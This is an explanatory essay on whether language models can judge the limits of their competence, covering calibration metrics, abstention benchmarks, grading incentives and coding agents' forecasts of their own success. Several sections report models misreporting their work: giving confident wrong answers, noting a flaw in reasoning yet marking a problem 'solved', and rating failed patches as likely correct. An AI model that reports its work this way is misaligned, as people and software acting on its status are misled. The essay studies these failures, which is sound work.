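# Can language models judge the limits of their own competence on open research problems?

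## What does it mean for a model to know the limits of its competence?

Researchers increasingly use language models to work on open research problems, which are questions nobody has answered yet. The model often works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as code execution or literature search. Self-assessment is the model's estimate of whether it will succeed, is succeeding or has succeeded at such a task. It matters because a model that fails can present a false result as true instead of reporting that it found nothing. On a verifiable task, an automatic check against a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker exposes the false result immediately, but on an open problem it may take up weeks of a specialist's time.

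Suppose a mathematician asks a model whether an open conjecture is worth a week of the model's work, and the model puts its chance of success at 70%. She needs to know what outcome the 70% refers to before she can use it.

### Before, during and after the attempt

A forecast on Monday morning helps her decide whether to start. On Wednesday, an estimate based on the work so far helps her decide whether to continue or spend the remaining days on another problem. On Sunday, the model gives her what it presents as a proof, and she now needs to judge whether the proof is correct rather than how likely the model is to succeed.

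In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents for all three judgements. They define the quantity being estimated as P(agent succeeds on task t | I), where I is the information the model has when asked: first the task description and existing code, then part of an attempt, then the finished change. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and named as the main risk that it might not know the exact identifier used in Chromium, the underlying browser code. The finished patch failed, but after reading it the same model had raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound.

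This one case shows that these are separate skills, and that evidence about one should not replace evidence about another. It cannot show that more information usually makes the estimate worse. Psychologists make similar distinctions for people. The review *Metacognition* (2021) separates judgements of learning, which are predictions made during study about whether one will recall an item later, from feelings of knowing, which come after a failed attempt at recall, and from confidence ratings, which come after a decision.

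### Three reasons to decline

Abstention means declining to give an answer, or reporting that the search found none, because an answer would be unreliable. A model could have quite different grounds for it. It may lack a piece of knowledge, say a lemma in a paper it has never seen. It may have the knowledge and still be unable to complete the argument. Or the conjecture may be ill-posed: its hypotheses contradict one another, or a missing condition leaves no definite claim to prove. The mathematician can supply a missing paper, wait for a stronger model or repair the statement, but a bare "I cannot solve this" leaves her guessing which of these to do. (That nobody has solved the problem yet is not a ground for declining. It is why she asked.)

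*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts the reasons a model might decline to answer by whether they lie in the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Human values cover refusals of harmful requests, which have little to do with competence. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate problems that contain a contradiction from sound problems that exceed the model's ability, and argue that models often mistake a contradiction for difficulty and go on to give an answer. In their tests, Gemini 3 solved 95% of recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but flagged only 21% of the problems into which they had planted a contradiction. GPT-5.1, at a low reasoning setting, solved fewer problems (62%) but flagged more of the contradictions (43%).

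Planted flaws may be easier or harder to see than the ones mathematicians make by accident. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes 99 accidental flaws from questions that reviewers had rejected for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A model scored only if it diagnosed the flaw. The best of the eleven models, GLM-5, diagnosed 49% of the flaws but solved fewer than 10% of the benchmark's hard valid problems. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed 41% of the flaws and solved 30% of those problems.

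Newer models have since done much better on a different test. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a twin with one value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible twins. The format helped, because every reply had to end in "solved" or "cannot solve", which reminded the models that they could decline.

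Even here, a model could be better at solving valid problems but worse at rejecting flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. The small open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and the only reason it gave each time was the difficulty of computing by hand. Its 10 correct rejections were therefore made for the wrong reason, but a score based only on verdicts would still count them as correct.

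Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 also made the opposite mistake, together failing to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, worked through a repaired version of the problem and then gave "solved" as its final status. Whether this is a failure to know one's limits seems to depend on how the reply is used. A mathematician who reads the whole reply gets what she needs, but software that reads only the final status does not. Wen and colleagues count such reframing as a failure rather than abstention, which seems right wherever somebody will act on the status.

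### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose now that the model's 70% is a success forecast, a probability that it gives before the attempt, and that the conjecture is well-posed. If the model finds a proof, we still can't tell whether 70% was a good forecast, since 95% would have looked just as good. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, make the same point about people who rate their own memory once on a scale of 1 to 10. A single rating cannot show whether the person is generally too confident or unable to tell good performance from bad. Testing for either problem takes many forecasts and many outcomes.

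Such a record can be used to measure two properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it solves about seven in ten of the problems to which it gives 70%. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher scores than failures, whatever the size of the scores. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a model that solves 40% of a set of problems (its base rate) would be perfectly calibrated if it said 40% every time, but the mathematician couldn't use those estimates to decide which problem to pick.

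Write pᵢ for the forecast on problem i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the model solves the problem and 0 if it does not. There are N problems. Overconfidence is the mean of the pᵢ minus the mean of the yᵢ, when that difference is positive. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and a model that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bands of probability. Band k holds nₖ forecasts with mean Pₖ, and the model solves a share Yₖ of the problems in it:

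ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |Pₖ − Yₖ|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random success had a higher score than a random failure. To compute it, compare every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success scored higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here are five invented forecasts, with a final pair of columns that will matter shortly.

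| Problem | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Forecast minus 0.3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The mean forecast is 0.70 and the success rate is 0.40, so overconfidence is 0.30. The Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time. Although the forecasts are too high, they rank the problems well. Two successes and three failures make six pairs, and the success had the higher forecast in five of them, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Problem A had a higher forecast than all three failures, and C had a higher forecast than D and E but not B. Subtracting 0.3 from every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged and lowers the Brier score to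 0.18.

Unlike the Brier score, ECE depends on how the forecasts are grouped into bands. If each of the five forecasts has its own band, ECE is 0.46; if all five share one band, it is 0.30. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, therefore asks anyone who reports ECE to specify how they computed it. The choice of bands can make a large difference when there are few forecasts, as it does here.

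Psychologists make the same distinction under other names. Fleming and Lau use "metacognitive bias" for the general tendency to give high confidence, and "metacognitive sensitivity" for the ability to tell one's correct judgements from one's errors. In one of their examples, a person answers 60% of quiz questions correctly, and gives 90% confidence to each correct answer and 80% to each wrong one. Her AUROC is 1, because she gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one. Her Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.262, which is again worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

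A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the loss comes from:

Brier = O + C − R

O is the variance of the outcomes, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. C measures miscalibration as the average squared gap between forecast and success rate within each band, here 0.262. R, the resolution, measures how far the bands' success rates spread around the overall rate. It reaches its maximum of 0.24 because one band holds only correct answers and the other only errors. O and R cancel, so the score equals C.

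AUROC also has a weakness. Fleming and Lau recommend it as free of bias, but they assume tasks of roughly constant difficulty and warn that it shifts with performance on the task. If a set mixes textbook exercises with famous conjectures, a model can get a high AUROC by telling one from the other, which someone who knew nothing about the model could also do. This hardly matters for choosing a problem, but it matters a good deal for the claim that a model knows something about *itself*. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025) compares 17 measures and finds that none is best on all criteria.

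### When to attempt and when to decline

Suppose a success is worth 1, an error is worth 0, and declining is worth c, somewhere between 0 and 1. For the mathematician, c is the value of spending the week on her next-best project, as a fraction of the value of a proof. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average. So the model should attempt the problem only when p exceeds c.

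*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule and shows that a penalty for errors can replace credit for declining. Giving 0 for declining and subtracting L = c/(1 − c) for an error leads to the same decisions as giving credit c for declining, so 75% credit corresponds to a penalty of 3. Ravikumar traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In its general form, the threshold for answering is the score for declining minus the score for an error, divided by the score for a correct answer minus the score for an error. When declining and errors both score 0, the threshold is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Most benchmarks score answers this way, which is why Kalai and colleagues hold that they reward guessing.

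The rule requires the true probability of success, so ranking the problems correctly is not enough. With c at 0.55 in the five-problem example, a model that acts on its own forecasts attempts A, B, C and D and declines E. It earns 2 for its successes and 0.55 for declining, a total of 2.55. Declining everything would have earned 2.75. With the lowered forecasts, the model attempts only A and earns 1 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.20. Both sets of forecasts rank the problems in the same order, so the difference in score comes entirely from the bias. Keeping the inflated forecasts and raising the threshold to 0.85 would have worked equally well.

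Real models show much the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts for coding tasks. Success earned $1, failure lost $1 and declining earned nothing, so the threshold for accepting was a 0.5 chance of success. They chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. All the models decided roughly as a rational agent would given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident through the series, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could see its earlier failures, came to accept about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve and its stated probabilities fell only a little, so in effect it had raised its threshold for accepting.

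### What changes on open problems

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make that correction because it received an indisputable result within minutes for each contract it accepted. An open conjecture has no known answer to check against. Specialists or a proof checker can judge a claimed proof, but a week without a proof does not show that the model could not have found one. If the model declines a problem, or the mathematician follows its advice not to start, nobody learns whether the attempt would have succeeded. The record then contains only problems that looked promising, so it is a poor guide to whether the model declines too often.

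Comparable cases are also scarce. Suppose the mathematician has tried the model on 20 similar conjectures and it has settled 8. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 22% to 61%. That interval assumes the problems are independent, but conjectures that can be settled by the same trick are not. Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Kaddour and colleagues had 100 coding tasks with hidden tests, and GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions before the attempt had an AUROC of 0.62 with an interval from 0.50 to 0.75, which is compatible with either useful foresight or none.

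The formulas above score each attempt as either a failure or a success (yᵢ = 0 or 1), but research often ends in a special case or a reduction to another open question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt 100 conjectures, and 75 attempts ended in only partial progress. Scoring such results as failures makes a model look more overconfident than giving them some credit would. Either convention can be reasonable, but the mathematician has to choose one before the attempt, because a generous reading afterwards can make almost any forecast look accurate.

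The outcome depends on resources too. In another experiment, on longer coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability of success within 70 tool calls. Without a limit of this kind, the question "Can you prove this?" has no definite probability as its answer. The mathematician should ask for the probability that this model, with these tools and one week of computing, produces a complete proof that a named verifier accepts, where the verifier is the person or program that judges the attempt.

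During a week of work, the model can also decline at many points. Ravikumar concedes that calibrated abstention has no clean counterpart in multi-step work, where the commitment builds up gradually. The threshold rule still gives some guidance if the model reapplies it each day, comparing its chance of success from then on with the value of the remaining time. Suppose a full week spent on other work is worth 0.35 of a proof, and the value of time is proportional to its length. On Monday the model should start only if its chance of success exceeds 35%. After five days, the remaining two are worth 0.10 of a proof, so the model should continue if its chance is 15%, even though that would have been too low to start on Monday.

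## How well do models know what they can answer when the answers are known?

Researchers can test a model's self-assessment by asking it thousands of factual questions with known answers, marking every response and comparing the marks with the model's confidence. They can't do this with open conjectures, whose answers are unknown. Question answering is therefore the best-measured case of self-assessment, and probably the easiest. If a model can't predict which dates it will get right, there is little reason to trust its predictions about which conjectures it can prove.

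### What chat training did to confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well the company's models could estimate two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is true, estimated after seeing the question and the answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before it proposes an answer. To get P(IK), they trained the model on questions it had earlier got right or wrong. With a suitable prompt, P(True) was better calibrated in larger models. P(IK) worked well on the kinds of question covered in training but was less well calibrated on new kinds.

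*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect a base model to be well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 80%, but only 60% of them are right. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the prediction error that training minimises, so training should already have done it. Chat training adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies that people or automatic graders prefer but does not correct the probabilities in this way. In OpenAI's 2023 tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage and less well calibrated after it.

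If chat training distorts the token probabilities, a model may still be able to report its confidence in words. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to do this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. However, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually too high and depended on the wording of the prompt.

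### How each method gets a confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The different dates suggest that it was guessing, but someone who saw only the first might not have been able to tell.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities of the letters A to D. A free answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. Instead, the experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and computes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the probabilities of those two words. Some companies do not give access to token probabilities, but the experimenter can still ask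 the model to state its confidence. After the model answers, a second prompt asks how likely the answer is to be correct, and a script reads the number from the reply.

A third method ignores what the model reports and checks whether it repeats itself. The experimenter draws, say, 16 answers to the same question with some randomness and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. The confidence in an answer is the share of the 16 that fall into its group. A model that knows a date should keep returning to it, while guesses should scatter, as they did for the birthday. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns the same groups into one number for the whole question. If pᵍ is the share of answers in group g, then

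Semantic entropy = −Σᵍ pᵍ log₂ pᵍ

It is 0 if all 16 answers agree and 4 if they are all different. If they split into groups of 12, 2, 1 and 1, it is about 1.2.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared the three methods on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for language models. They used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model, and left out replies in which it declined to answer. Their calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps weigh more than they do in ECE.

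| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The first two methods did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, because nearly all their scores were close to certainty. The scores were also incoherent, since the model was almost sure of several incompatible answers to the same question. The probabilities of those answers should add up to 1, but when the model stated them as numbers, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Matta and colleagues note that these results contradict earlier work, which found both methods well calibrated. The difference may come from the harder questions or from the model.

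Agreement worked much better, but it requires 16 answers instead of one and measures belief imperfectly. Rewording a question changed agreement by 0.16 on average. Another set included two-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Supplying the first answer should make such a question easier, yet on 31% of them agreement was higher for the full question than for the second step alone. Taking more samples also won't expose an error the model has learned, such as a false date, because the model will repeat it in every answer.

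A fourth approach is to look inside the model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before writing the first word of its reply, a model scores every word that could come next. They took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. As a test of whether a question was answerable, the margin had a mean AUROC of 0.81 across the models and three sets of questions (range 0.64 to 0.91). The margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

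Nguyen and colleagues then traced the margin to its sources. A small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components, accounted for the decision. Components in the earlier layers built up a push towards answering, and later ones pushed back, often too weakly. Strengthening the later components, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering. The information was there, in this account, but it did not control the reply. (A limit of the study is that "unanswerable" here means unanswerable for anybody, for instance because a supporting document is missing. A model might notice that and still not know which answerable questions are beyond it.)

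All four methods produce a score, and questions with known answers can be used to set how high it must be before the model should answer. Nguyen and colleagues used half of their labelled questions to train a small network on the internal activity of the components they had found, then used the network to decide when the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the model's own margin, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

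Conformal methods use the labelled questions to set a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose there are n of them, and e of the model's wrong answers have a score above some threshold. Choose the lowest threshold for which

(e + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerated rate of wrong answers. With 199 labelled questions and α at 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong answers. The chance that the model gives a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 10%, whatever the quality of the score. A poor score simply forces the model to decline more often, perhaps always. The 10% is a share of all questions, so if the model answers only half of them, up to a fifth of the answers it does give may be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the next question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, which is why its use in research is a separate problem.

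### Do models use their own confidence?

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which the model itself, rather than an experimenter or a program, has to act on its confidence. For each question, the model can answer or pass to a teammate whose record it has seen, and it tries to get the team as many right answers as possible. Eight of the 11 models did better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. When the experimenters rewrote the factual questions as multiple choice, several of the models that had failed succeeded, so part of the difficulty was producing an answer rather than recognising one.

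The overall result can hide a model's self-knowledge if the model passes on too many or too few questions. The experimenters therefore also checked how well each model's choices to answer or pass correlated with whether it had got the same questions right in an earlier test. Most models showed some self-knowledge on this measure, but the highest correlation was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the correlation may come from surface clues such as the length of the question. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, up to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

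### Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are less likely than other models to notice that a question has no answer. The researchers assembled 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had a false premise or no known answer, and others lacked essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. They also made new ones by deleting everything but the final question from mathematics and science problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and they counted a caveat or a request for clarification as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges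 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models. Abstention recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning model built from it. It was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.43 for its reasoning version, s1.1. The falls are 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% appears to mean percentage points. The mean relative fall is about 35%.

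Two pairs of models are a small sample, and both reasoning models were trained to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger model. Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and the evidence about the effect of that method is weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues could isolate this stage in Tülu 3, a family of open models, because its developers published a version after each step of training. Average recall fell from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.69, but those two may differ in other ways as well. The 24% figure therefore gives less support than Ravikumar suggests to his argument that reinforcement learning on right answers selects against declining to answer.

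The two reasoning models, which rarely abstained, often expressed doubt in the chain of thought but left it out of the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which reasoning models detect that a problem is unsolvable but do not decline to answer. As s1.1's thinking allowance rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) that described when to abstain did raise recall, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this repairs the underlying reasoning. But a general instruction supplies no information about the particular question, so the model must already have been able to detect the additional unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

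Models did best on questions to which nobody knows the answer, with nearly perfect recall on one such dataset. These questions look the most like open research problems, but a model can know from general knowledge that a conjecture is unsolved without knowing whether it could solve it.

None of the 20 models in AbstentionBench dates from 2026, so the 24% figure should not be applied to current models. Ravikumar still relied on that figure in September 2026. The strongest recent models rejected every flawed problem in Yang and Wang's test, which suggests that newer models behave differently, but that test was much narrower and its format encouraged models to decline.

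### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they don't know an answer because of how exams are graded. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing gives it 64 right and 36 wrong on average, while declining gives it 60 right and none wrong. Grading by accuracy therefore favors guessing. If each error subtracts one point, guessing scores 28 on average and declining still scores 60. If each error subtracts three points, guessing scores −44.

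The threshold rule gives the same result for a single question. If there is no penalty for errors, it is worth guessing even a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up selecting models that guess.

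This explains why guessing survives later training. They argue that it begins in the first stage of training. A base model can't tell an obscure person's true birthday from the 364 other dates using text alone, so if its probabilities are calibrated, it must give some probability to false dates. In a simplified model of such facts, they prove that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. "Calibrated" here describes the probabilities a model gives to possible texts. A chat model that declines to name a birthday is miscalibrated in this sense, but the confidence it states in its answers can still be perfectly calibrated.

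In the 2026 version of the work, Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple remedy scores under accuracy grading. Each of four frontier models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. It kept the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't. The table shows percentages of all questions, except in the last column. The wrong and declined shares are derived from the published scores and may be off by a point or so because of rounding.

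| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 72 |
| with the check | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 53 |
| with the check | 42 | 14 | 44 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 51 |
| with the check | 36 | 15 | 49 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 55 |
| with the check | 34 | 20 | 46 | 63 |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the safer system would look worse on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The grading method also changes the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 comes last by 12 points on accuracy, but it moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 when the grading subtracts one point for each error.

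Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can work out when guessing would raise its expected score. With a stated penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The check now improved all four models' scores, including when the instructions set no penalty. In that case, the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer instead of declining.

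### Is the grading really to blame?

Ravikumar, who largely agrees with Kalai and colleagues, argues that benchmark reform is necessary. He acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made their models better at abstaining through honesty training, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. But he says such training helps only where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and he conjectures that it does not help where the model is wrongly confident. He would drop the claim that reform is necessary if training alone brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable questions.

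I think the objection has more force than this reply allows.

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the SimpleQA questions unprompted, although accuracy grading gives no credit for declining. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also declines often, and as a result scores slightly lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini, which answers almost everything and gets over three quarters wrong. Developers evidently do sometimes accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors, even though accuracy grading discourages this.

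The experiment itself raises a second difficulty. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline everything. The rules no longer rewarded guessing, but the models may have been unable to tell which of their answers were doubtful, or training may have left a habit of answering that an instruction could not undo. Only the second explanation fits the claim that past grading is to blame, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

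The experiment also does not show that developers would adopt the check if the scoring changed. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". Penalties can also reward models for not answering. When Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA with one point off per error, all of them scored lower than a system that never answered would have. He therefore wants leaderboards to show results at several penalties and how often each model declines. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the 2025 version, that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always abstain. That is true, but abstaining only makes a model less useful if it does not know when to abstain.

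### The latest measurements

With one point off per error, the best of those 2024 models, o1-preview, scored −5.4 on a scale of 100. The four frontier models of 2025 all scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 43. They may have become better at knowing their limits, or they may just have known more. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual benchmark that penalises wrong guesses, helps to separate the two with its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The SimpleQA results give the following hallucination rates, in percent.

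| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 43 | 48 | 84 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 49 | 44 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 29 | 36 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 37 | 30 | 48 |

Each company's newer models made fewer errors mainly because they knew more answers. When they didn't know an answer, they guessed about as often as the company's earlier models had. Gemini 3 Pro, which knew the most answers, guessed in more than nine out of ten such cases. The test settings may have differed between the two years, so changes of a few points aren't meaningful, but the difference in guessing rates between companies is large.

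Ravikumar reports that only three of 36 models scored above zero on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 hallucination rates on this benchmark of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are second-hand, and other columns in the same table appear to contain mistakes, so the rates are at most weak evidence that the difference between the companies has persisted.

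*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36 people. Its tests of metacognition and self-awareness included stating confidence and saying whether one could solve a problem, using questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Most models fell well short of the human averages in both areas, but the scoring makes this hard to interpret. The test of knowing one's limits is scored by how often a model's "yes" or "no" matches its result, so a model that fails 90% of the questions can score 90% by always saying "no". The confidence test uses ECE, which does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

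Calibration is also hard to compare between models that decline questions at different rates. As Ravikumar points out, a model that answers only when it is confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone. A fair comparison would require both models to answer the same share of questions, but on SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered 93% and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 67%.

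## Can models predict whether they will complete a long task?

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, two collections of issues from real software projects. To fix a fault in a large program, a coding agent may read dozens of files, run commands and rewrite its own code. Experimenters then judge its success by running a held-back set of tests on the finished code. Like research, these tasks take many steps, but experimenters can score every forecast a model makes of its own success.

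### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with a simpler case. They showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked for the percentage chance that it would solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The model then wrote the code in a separate step. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

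Barkan and colleagues found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models did not generally do better. When they ordered the models in each family by general benchmark scores, the Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either overconfidence or AUROC. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise from a low level, but most still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

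Kaddour and colleagues tested agents on 100 longer tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. One agent did the work, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to look for bugs. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals for AUROC in brackets where the paper reports them.

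| Model and actual success rate | Estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, finding bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, finding bugs | 62% | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
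| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, finding bugs | 47% | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Pro gave almost every task a 99% chance of success beforehand but solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Its predictions barely distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

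The errors also tended toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

For all three models, the estimate made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. But the intervals overlap heavily, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant. The three models also faced the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

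### Learning from failures that cost money

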